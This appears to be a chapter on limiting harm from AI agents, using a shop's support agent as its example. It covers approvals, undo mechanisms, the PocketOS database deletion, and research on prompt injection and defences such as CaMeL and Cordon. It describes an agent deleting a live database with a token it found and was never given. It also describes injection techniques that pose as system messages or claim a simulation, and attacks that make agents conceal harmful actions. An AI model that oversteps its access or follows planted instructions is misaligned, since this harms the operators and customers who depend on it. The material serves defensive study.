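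### Asking about fewer things

An approval step can catch a mistake when the person knows something the runtime doesn't, for instance that a customer phoned yesterday to cancel her order. The objection is that people stop reading the prompts. In its response to NIST, Anthropic (2026) calls approval of each action an important backstop, but warns that users get used to clicking through hundreds of prompts and recommends that they also review a short plan before the work starts. Claude Code's users do reject 39 per cent of plans, although many may want a different plan rather than a safer one.

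The shop's runtime should rarely ask the manager for approval. If the agent handles 200 tickets a day and she spends 33 seconds approving each one, approvals take 110 minutes of her day. If the runtime refuses edits to more than one record, allows small refunds to the original card, and asks only about payments to new recipients, she may get five requests a day. The runtime should also limit how many requests can be waiting for her, because a hijacked agent can keep asking until she gives in. Kodathala and colleagues found no such limit in any of the seven runtimes where they could test for one.

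Nobody has shown that the shop's approver would catch a fraudulent payment if she saw only one a year. The shop can find out by occasionally adding fake requests to pay a stranger, with payment disabled, and counting how often she refuses them.

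## Which of an agent's effects can be undone?

Some wrong actions will get past every preview and approval, and the harm they do then depends on whether they can be undone. Suppose a shop's agent puts the wrong delivery address in a customer's record, refunds 38 dollars for a lamp that arrived intact, and emails one customer's home address to another. The shop can restore the old delivery address, and it may get the 38 dollars back if it asks. It can't undo the disclosure of the home address once the other customer has read the email.

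### Restoring, compensating and recording

Restoring returns things to exactly how they were. Compensating leaves the effect in place and offsets it with a further action. Recording only shows what happened, so the shop can use a log of the leaked email to see whom to warn, but it can't take the email back.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether their effects can be undone. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it undoes the change. Booking a ticket is compensable if the traveller can cancel for a fee, and deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible. The paper argues that how hard an action is to undo depends on the tools, and that a better model can't change this once it has acted. This follows from the paper's definitions, so it isn't much of a finding, but it means that to make mistakes easier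 to recover from, operators have to change the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel, or move the irreversible step to the end of the task.

Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of somebody else's address, so the name of the tool isn't enough to tell whether its effect is compensable.

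### Three conditions for an exact undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. The principal must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose an agent changes a delivery address to the wrong one. The runtime saved the old address before the edit, and the shop's own token is enough to write it back. Until someone uses the new address, the shop can restore the record exactly. Once the parcel carrier has collected a lamp with the wrong address on its label, the shop can still correct the record, but that won't bring the lamp back.

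A system has to record the prior state before anyone knows that an action is wrong. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for a command line that takes instructions in plain language. Each command changes the real files directly, and the system saves the old versions in a separate layer. To undo a command, it copies them back. The user can do this long afterwards and keep the results of later commands, as long as the disk has room for the old versions. The layer can't reverse calls to outside services, so NaSh would block them unless the user gives permission.

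### Five classes of effect

Waghmare and Sufi's Reversibility Classes scheme gives every tool call a class from R0 to R4. The examples here apply their criteria to the shop.

| Class | Criterion | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the model changes | Look up an order | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions for exact restoration hold | Correct a phone number after saving the old one | Act, then notify |
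| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Book a courier that the shop can cancel for 5 dollars | Ask, or use a budget agreed beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Issue a refund, which only the customer or her bank can send back | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No action can recall the effect or make up for it | Email a home address to a stranger | Never act alone |

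A shop has no compensating action of its own for a wrong refund. Refunds are easy to misclassify as harmless because they are the usual compensation for a wrong charge.

The classifier looks up each tool in a list of declared classes and treats unlisted tools as R4. Rules can lower the class for particular arguments. Such a rule should describe a safe form of the call, because looking for dangerous words isn't enough. For example, a database query that starts with SELECT, the command for reading, can still call a function that changes data. An operator can also lower a call to R1 by having the runtime save the prior state first, but if the save fails, the original class applies. No operator can lower the class of a disclosure. The classifier doesn't make the backup or test whether it works.

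Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They rated 333 of the tools R0. Of the other 203, they rated 115 R4 and only 31 R1. These ratings are drafts made with the help of AI.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, and 75 of those ratings matched the draft. This was not an independent check, since Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. Of the 31 tools that the draft put in R1, the level for exact undos, the review left one there and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might see a change and who would carry out the recovery. Given how few of the R1 ratings survived the review, a shop shouldn't rely on an exact undo that it hasn't tried.

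Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs containing half-written text. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in an unsaved rich editor didn't come back in any of the three. The browser versions and test methods differed, so the engine may not be the reason, but "close a tab" clearly doesn't belong to a single class.

### Would the classes have stopped attacks?

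Waghmare and Sufi also used 2,158 recorded agent runs, from AgentDojo and a customer-service test called τ²-bench, to work out where different rules would have paused the agent for approval. Under their main rule, the session guard, once the agent has read any data, every call that could send something out is classed as R4 unless its destination is on an approved list.

The attacker reached his goal in 47 of the runs. For 29 of them, Waghmare and Sufi could tell which action had done it.

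| Rule | Attack actions paused | Approval requests in 1,209 honest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web pages treated as ordinary reading | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The five classes catch 11 more attacks than a plain read/write rule, with nine more requests, but all 11 depend on treating a web page fetch as a way for data to leave. This is sensible, since a link can carry a customer's address out, but a shop could add the same data-flow rule to a plain read/write rule without using five classes. All 11 cases also come from AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace.

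The recordings come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a replay can't show what an agent would have tried after a refusal. "Paused" means only that someone is prompted. The session guard would have prompted someone in 651 of the 770 honest runs that originally succeeded, and people who see that many prompts tend to stop reading them.

### Sagas

Database designers had to deal with half-finished work long before agents existed. A database can cancel a short transaction, but it can't keep records locked for hours while a long task finishes. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a task into short steps that take effect at once, each with a compensating action. They called the sequence a saga. If the task fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

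T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Here T is a step and C is its compensation. Suppose the shop's runtime could also reserve stock, charge cards and book couriers. To replace a broken lamp, the agent reserves a new one, charges 6 dollars because the new model is more expensive, and tries to book a courier, but none is available. The runtime then refunds the 6 dollars and releases the reserved lamp. Each compensation can time out like any other request, so it needs an idempotency key too.

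The result is acceptable but differs from the starting state. The customer's card statement shows a charge and a refund, and somebody else who wanted that lamp may have bought one elsewhere in the meantime.

Several agent systems now use the idea. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, SagaLLM (2025), in which a language model writes the compensations while it plans the work. This saves effort, but a model that has misunderstood a step may well write the wrong compensation for it.

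Zhai and colleagues developed a rule for how far an agent should go back when a user changes her mind halfway through a task. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, returns to the point just before it, and keeps everything earlier. If the customer wants her lamp sent to her office instead, the agent rebooks the courier and keeps the reservation. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave about as good results as starting again, and the agent discarded less than a tenth as many finished steps.

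A saga needs something to set off the compensations, usually a failed step. When the agent refunded the ten-week-old rug, every step succeeded.

### Holding effects back until the task is complete

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, avoid much of the need for compensation by delaying the effects. Their runtime handles a task in this way:

1. It makes changes to files in a shadow copy, which the agent can read but other programs can't.
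2. It puts outward actions, such as messages and calls to other services, in an outbox without sending them.
3. It records which earlier results went into each new result.
4. At the end, it checks the whole task against the user's request, the agent's authority and the policy.
5. If the task passes, it applies the changes and sends what is in the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and drafts a message to the team's chat channel. Each step is routine, and the summary may not contain the key in its original form. Because Cordon has recorded that the message comes from text containing a secret, the runtime can stop the message while it is still in the outbox.

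Chen and colleagues built 45 risky multi-step workflows. A plain agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and noticed five only after the effect had gone out. Cordon stopped all 45.

This demonstrates the mechanism well but is weak evidence of how it would perform in use. Chen and colleagues wrote the system and the tests, and the tests cover five kinds of risk where handling them requires exactly the information Cordon collects. The 14 is also a total over nine kinds of defence with five cases each, so it doesn't show how many cases an organisation would stop by combining several of those defences. Even if the 45 workflows were a random sample of some larger set, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of about 6 per cent, and attackers don't choose their cases at random.

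Cordon seems to interfere little with ordinary work. On part of one public benchmark, the agent's success rate was 87.5 per cent without Cordon and 90 per cent with it. On part of another, it was 100 per cent both ways. Discarding a failed piece of work took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could then continue correctly in all 15 trials. Developers often rely on Git, a version-control program, to undo a coding agent's changes. In the same trials, Git's ordinary restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences, because Git didn't track everything the agent had touched.

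A refund waiting in the outbox produces no confirmation, so an agent that needs the provider's answer for its next step can't continue. Gyawali and colleagues suggest that the runtime should skip ahead to any work that doesn't depend on the answer, then ask the user about all the waiting calls together once nothing else is left. This reduces interruptions, but some calls still have to go out before the task is complete. After that, Cordon can only keep a record and help with compensation. It also can't hold back the effects of a tool it doesn't intercept, and the final check will pass the rug refund unless the policy includes the 30-day limit.

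### Searching for a way back before acting

Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, lets an action go ahead at once if it can first find a way to reverse it. A person writes down in advance which tools undo which others, and how well. An exact inverse scores up to 1, a compensation scores less according to what it loses, and an effect with no way back scores 0. POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse the proposed call and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step:

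φ(sequence) = min φ(step)

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no sequence or if φ is below 0.80. A sequence with scores of 1 and 0.855 passes. A single email in the task brings φ to 0. POLAR doesn't test the sequence by running it.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models, most of them small, on simulated airline, retail and telecom work. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and type of work, with the clearest gains for four of the weaker models on airline tasks. In retail, the score of the open model gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked 150 of that model's attempts to process a return and 103 to process an exchange, although customers can have good reasons to ask for either.

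Another test makes it doubtful that the search helped at all. Kang and colleagues ran a version that recognised only exact inverses. The airline tools had none, so this version refused nearly every change. Their main test model's score still rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 rise with the full system. They acknowledge that the score measures finished tasks, not prevented harm.

POLAR's rule would suit the shop badly because it would block all refunds, which the shop can't reverse by itself, and issuing them is a large part of the agent's job. Holding each refund in an outbox for an hour would at least let somebody cancel it.

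### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent used by PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Jer Crane, it was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across a credential that didn't match. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host.

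To do that, the agent needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, but it allowed every operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. Crane said Railway gave no warning of this when the company created the token.

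The agent then sent a single request, which Abdelwahab reprints in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on Railway's blog. It contains the token, the command to delete a volume and the volume's identifier, but nothing to show whether the volume belongs to staging or to the live system. The agent had assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the whole deletion took nine seconds. It erased the live data and the backups too, because Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself.

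Afterwards Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. This explanation, which many reports called a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it on request after the event. Guessing does fit what happened, though.

Railway could already undo volume deletions made on its website, because it kept the data for 48 hours. Deletions through its API had no such delay. Another customer lost a volume that way on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent. By Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, deleting a volume was R3 on the website, where a person could cancel it, and R4 through the API, which the agent used.

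Reports conflict about how much data PocketOS recovered. The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation* reports a partial restore with significant gaps. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jacobs writes that only a three-month-old backup was usable and that all data since then was permanently lost. He describes Crane rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Techzine also reports that the company could not fully recover the last few months of data. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* quotes a 27 April post in which Crane says that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware adds that the restoration was "apparently in full" and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site.

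These accounts most likely differ because they describe different days. Thirty hours after the deletion, Crane was still saying that Railway couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible, and an article written then would naturally treat the data as lost. His later post is better evidence of the outcome, although nobody seems to have published a comparison of the data before and after. Even a full recovery would not undo the disruption of the days when rental companies had no record of their bookings.

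Railway has since changed the tool so that deletions through the interface now also wait 48 hours, according to its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). Amazon's cloud service had introduced a similar protection a few months earlier, with a retention period that the customer sets, according to AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025). Both protections work even if the agent's behavior doesn't improve.

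### When a rollback erases other people's work

Suppose the shop's agent overwrites 4,000 delivery addresses at nine in the morning, and the manager notices at noon. She could restore last night's backup, but she would lose the 60 legitimate changes that customers and staff have made since then.

Using small files, Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit after a colleague had edited the same file. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. Restoring the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit preserved the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. A merge, which compares the versions piece by piece, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

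In another test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with that row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check against that original state would have missed the loss and reported a perfect recovery.

The runtime should restore each of the 4,000 addresses separately, and only if the row still holds the value the agent wrote. Waghmare and Sufi tried such a conditional update. It restored the agent's row when someone had changed a different row, and did nothing when someone had changed the same one. They used only a couple of test databases and made the changes one after another, so the result doesn't cover edits made during the rollback.

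Version checks also miss some conflicts. In an example from Gyawali and colleagues, an agent installs a program, and another program installed later depends on it. Nobody has changed the first program, so removing it looks safe, but doing so breaks the second.

### Undo against an attacker

If an agent overpays an honest customer by 38 dollars, the customer may send the money back when the shop asks, but a fraudster won't and has probably emptied the account. A compensating action that depends on the other party's cooperation therefore works much better against an agent's mistakes than against a person who wanted the result.

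Disclosure is worse because the attacker keeps his copy whatever the shop restores. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Incident Report* that an intruder at Railway obtained and decrypted customers' variables from up to about 100,000 workspaces in October 2026. Variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. Replacing a stolen key stops the old one from working, which limits further harm but can't reverse anything the thief has already done with it. The shop has no way to replace some other kinds of disclosed data, such as a customer's home address.

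An attacker can also destroy the backups first. The agent at PocketOS deleted them by accident, but someone who wanted to do lasting damage would look for them. A backup helps only if the agent's credentials can't delete or overwrite it. Keeping copies in several places isn't enough if one account controls them all. When Google Cloud deleted an Australian fund's systems in 2024, copying between regions didn't help. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), a backup with a different company saved the data.

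A delay such as Railway's 48 hours helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an attacker deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, the shop has until 6 p.m. on Sunday to notice. Railway emails administrators a link that cancels the deletion, according to a support reply in Railway's *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. The shop's agent has a mailbox login, so the notice should go to an address the agent can't access.

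The undo function also needs protection, because anyone who can trigger it can reverse the shop's corrections. If the manager blocks a fraudster's account, the fraudster may use his next ticket to instruct the agent to restore the account record to its previous version. The attack that made an agent pay Bob twice by restoring a checkpoint was of this type. Reversing a change should therefore require at least as much authority as making it.

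An attacker who controls the runtime may also control the record of earlier values, and can write a false "old" address for the shop to restore. The database should keep that record itself, under a credential the runtime doesn't have. If the attacker has been altering a few records a week for three months, a shop that keeps 30 days of backups has no clean copy to restore.

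## What limits the harm a prompt-injected agent can do?

Once the shop's agent has emailed a home address to a stranger, no rollback can undo the disclosure. If an instruction planted in a ticket caused the email, the model could have prevented it by ignoring the instruction, or the runtime could have prevented it by refusing to send to the stranger's email address. Developers have made models much better at ignoring planted instructions, but how much the shop can rely on this depends on why models follow them at all.

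### Why a model obeys a stranger

The model receives the manager's instructions and the ticket as one text. Markers show where each part begins, but the model processes these as text too. It gives the manager's instructions priority only because its training made that likely.

*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a response to NIST from the AI search company Perplexity, traces prompt injection to the lack of separation between code and data. A computer carries out code and works on data, and many attacks trick it into running data as code. In SQL injection, for example, a visitor types a database command into a website's name field, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never looks for commands in the name. A language model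 has no such separate input, so the text that tells it which tools to call arrives in the same stream as the text it is supposed to work on.

The shop can't just tell the model to ignore every instruction in a ticket, because the agent's job includes following instructions like "Please send the replacement to my office." A forged approval note differs from that request in who wrote it, which the model can't reliably tell from the words. Anthropic similarly told NIST that an agent has no reliable way to distinguish a tool's legitimate output from instructions hidden in it.

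### Four ways in

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates four kinds of attack by what the attacker controls. In all four, the attacker can't change the model's weights or the runtime's code.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The request itself | A visitor types instructions into the shop's chat window |
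| Indirect injection | Something the agent reads while it works on an honest request | A line hidden in an attached document |
| Poisoned memory | A note the agent saved in an earlier session | "This customer has standing approval for refunds" |
| Poisoned skill | An add-on or a tool's description | A returns add-on that also sends each order to its author |

An agent with a poisoned memory or skill counts as compromised.

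A malicious support ticket is a direct injection if the runtime passes it to the model as the user's request, and an indirect injection if the request is "answer ticket 512" and a tool fetches the ticket. Fetching the ticket with a tool is safer because developers train models to give tool results less authority than requests.

Ruan and colleagues built a system in which a language model rewrites the runtime's defences after each failure. Against these defences, direct injection still succeeded in 15.4 per cent of tests, poisoned skills in 10.2 per cent, poisoned memory in 6.7 per cent and indirect injection in 1.0 per cent. Handwritten defences let through between 13 and 66 per cent of attacks. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the defences would probably succeed more often.

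Poisoned memory is hard to catch because, as Anthropic points out, a filter may have cleared the text long before the agent acts on it, and by then the action looks like normal reasoning from trusted notes. An agent can also poison its own memory by saving a mistaken inference. Skills and tools that run on someone else's server carry a different risk, because the operator can change them after the organization using them has approved them. A locally installed tool stays at the version the organization inspected.

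### The confused deputy

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a similar problem in a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

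Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used the system operator's authority to do what the user asked. Nobody stole a password, and every permission check worked correctly.

The shop's agent is in the same position. An attacker who can't issue a refund himself can use the shop's authority by getting the agent to issue one, and the payment provider sees a genuine key. Li and colleagues at Perplexity warn that when there are several agents, one with few privileges can pass the attacker's instruction to one with many, which gives him more authority to use.

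Hardy's remedy was to attach authority to the request. The user would give the compiler permission to write one file, and the compiler would use that permission, instead of its own, to write the debugging output. In the shop, an action prompted by a ticket should likewise use the customer's permissions. If the runtime gives the agent access to only the logged-in customer's orders when it opens a ticket, an instruction planted there can't make the agent access anyone else's.

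A more general remedy follows from a simple bound. Let q be the chance that a planted text takes control of the model, and L the largest loss that the runtime's permissions allow after the model has read it. The expected loss from one attempt is then at most

q × L

Better training lowers q, and tighter permissions lower L. If an attacker keeps trying, the chance of at least one success can approach certainty, and then only a low L protects the shop. The shop should therefore restrict what the agent may do once it has read anything a stranger could have written.

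### Three capabilities and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, proposed checking whether an agent combines three capabilities, which he called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because he has to get an instruction to the agent, have it find something worth taking, and have it send that data out. Removing any one capability prevents the theft.

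The shop's agent has all three. It has to read tickets, but the runtime could restrict its emails to the address on the customer's account and its lookups to that customer's orders. The runtime would also have to block less obvious ways of sending data out, such as fetching a web address that contains the stolen data.

Willison's test is about stolen data, so it doesn't cover a planted line that obtains a 90-dollar refund. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is broader. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

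- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Refunds and edited records now count, as well as emails.

Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads tickets and can delete them could delete a day's complaints without access to customer records. Limiting an agent to two properties therefore doesn't make it safe. The rule's fallback is also weak if it means a person clicking "approve", since most of Anthropic's paid testers let a plainly dangerous command through.

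The shop could instead split the work between two sessions. The first has no tools, and it reads the ticket and fills in a form. The second has the tools and acts on the form without ever seeing the ticket. If the form accepts only an order number and a reason from a fixed list, an instruction planted in the ticket can at worst cause a wrong entry. But if someone adds a free-text summary field, the planted instruction can reach the session with the tools.

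### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns this kind of split into a general design. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model sees only the principal's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that sets out every step.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores what the tools return in variables, and the privileged model never sees their contents.
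3. Where the program needs to get something out of untrusted text, it asks a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. A value computed from others inherits their origins.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those origins against a policy.

For the broken lamp, the program might find the order on the customer's account, have the quarantined model check whether the ticket reports damage, and refund the recorded price if the result is yes and the delivery was less than 30 days ago. A planted instruction to send the customer list reaches only the quarantined model, which can return only yes or no. The program has no step that sends the list, and nothing in the ticket can add one.

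The planted line can still change a decision from no to yes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering", in which untrusted data can choose between paths already in the program but can't create a new one. A customer can do the same thing without any injection by lying about a torn rug, and CaMeL doesn't prevent either.

The record of origins helps when a planned action uses untrusted data. Suppose the customer's card has expired and the program takes a bank account number from the ticket. Paying a refund is part of the plan, so the plan alone won't prevent a payment to a stranger. But the interpreter has recorded that the number came from the ticket, and a policy can block payments to any account number with that origin. Cordon tracks origins in a similar way while it holds back a task's effects, and both systems need someone to write the policy.

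### How many tasks CaMeL loses

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent with CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, the public test suite, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL eliminates nearly all of the suite's injection attacks with comparable task performance.

Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but find a larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL finished only 29 of 97 benign tasks, while SecureClaw's own defence finished 59. Because the paper presents a rival defence, its adaptation may not show CaMeL at its best. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who build on CaMeL and have no reason to understate its performance, measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models on a different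 set of tasks. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points, so it may shrink as models get better at planning.

Much of the loss arises because the privileged model has to write its code before any tool output exists. To handle a tool's output, it needs an exact description of the format, which Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add to every tool. If a document calls for a step that nobody foresaw, the program can't take it.

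This is worst for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the plan has to allow for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an adapted CaMeL needed plans with an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches in AgentDojo. A model's judgement decided 24 of those 40 branches. Planted text might steer the agent at each of these, so the guarantee against new steps protects less when the plan already contains so many steps.

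Open-ended work is hard for other defences too. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five on tasks that change as the agent works. The best, a model trained to resist injection called Meta SecAlign, finished about 80 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks but only 53.4 per cent of the changing ones. The success rate of attacks rose more than fourfold, from 1.9 per cent on AgentDojo.

### When one agent instructs another

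CaMeL protects a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants over Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans, but the coordinator passed on the summary, including the planted instruction, in its message to the third agent, which sends notifications. The third agent treated that message as its user's request, planned accordingly and emailed the applicants' data to the outside address.

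They call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to the next. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable to it if even one tool returns untrusted data.

The fix gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests on 949 attacked tasks with each of five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of tasks on average without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with the fix. The fix lowered task success by another 3.2 points on the other task set. The rule against instructions that depend on tool output is a better reason to trust the fix than the zero success rate, because the attacks came from an adapted version of AgentDojo and nobody tuned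 them against the new design.

The 12.9 per cent also combines very different results across models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of tasks with GPT-4.1 and in none with GPT-5.5. If a model resists every attack without CaMeL, adding it does not seem worth losing 13 points of task success.

### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition that tested models' own resistance to these attacks, in which every model failed at least once. The security company Gray Swan hosted it with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers as partners. Each participant could write the text for one gap in something the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment, and had to get the agent to take a particular harmful action. In nearly all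 scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide what had happened. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

The other eight models fell between the two extremes. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but one was nearly twice as easy to hijack as the other.

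Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts, but participants still found at least one that worked in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 per cent. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in all 37. The rate per attempt is more relevant when a defender expects one careless attempt, and the share of scenarios is more relevant when the attacker is expected to persist.

The success rates are also lower because an attack counts only if the agent hides it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took it in 1 to 3 per cent of attempts. A shop that refunds a fraudster loses the money even if the agent mentions the refund afterwards, so the rate of harmful actions, concealed or not, matters more to the shop.

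In other respects the test was harsher than real life. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, and the organisers asked for the filters some companies put around their models to be turned off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, since a more skilful attacker could succeed more often than the participants did.

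Most of the successful texts imitated something with more authority than an email, such as a system message, the user's own reply, a tool's output or the model's reasoning. One family of attacks relied on the claim that the model was inside a simulation, and with minor changes it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who can break the most resistant model, Opus 4.5, can probably break the others too, because attacks that succeeded against it also worked on every other model between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Attacks that succeeded against weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

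### Rates in late 2026

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and newer models do much better. Attacks carried over from the competition succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to Google's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, as cited in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). These Google DeepMind researchers investigated whether that result meant the problem was solved.

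They replaced the human attackers with 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and a ranking of the best texts so far, and together had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. An attack counted only if the target model made one specific, unrelated tool call with practically every detail right. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the results were:

| Target model | Scenarios broken within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
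|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

The attacker's ability made a large difference. As the attacker, the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash broke none of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios in 150 tries, so a tester with only that attacker might have declared Argon safe. Adding each successful attack to a shared library also helped. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, an attacker that did this broke 95 per cent of scenarios within 150 tries, compared with about 65 per cent when the library stayed fixed.

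These figures overstate the danger to a finished product because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google puts around its models and asked for harmless actions, such as logging someone's vital signs during a tutoring task. A model might have refused plainly harmful ones. In a smaller test against Gemini 3.6 Flash with those protections on, a weaker attacker succeeded in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries.

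*INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks compromised 19.6 per cent of runs on average across 19 models, many of them small or old. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the more resistant at 8.4 per cent, but its task success fell from 75.0 to 52.6 per cent under attack. Planted text can thus keep an agent from doing its job without taking control of it, and the compromise rate alone doesn't measure that harm.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents. Against Claude Sonnet 5, attempts to override its instructions succeeded 0 per cent of the time and attempts to extract data succeeded 2 per cent of the time. The average across all types of attack was 10.7 per cent, so at least one other type must have worked far more often. Against GPT-4o, attempts to falsify the document succeeded every time. Training a model to ignore an attacker's commands may do little against an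 attacker who supplies false facts, because the model is supposed to use the facts it reads.

### Resistant enough, or guaranteed?

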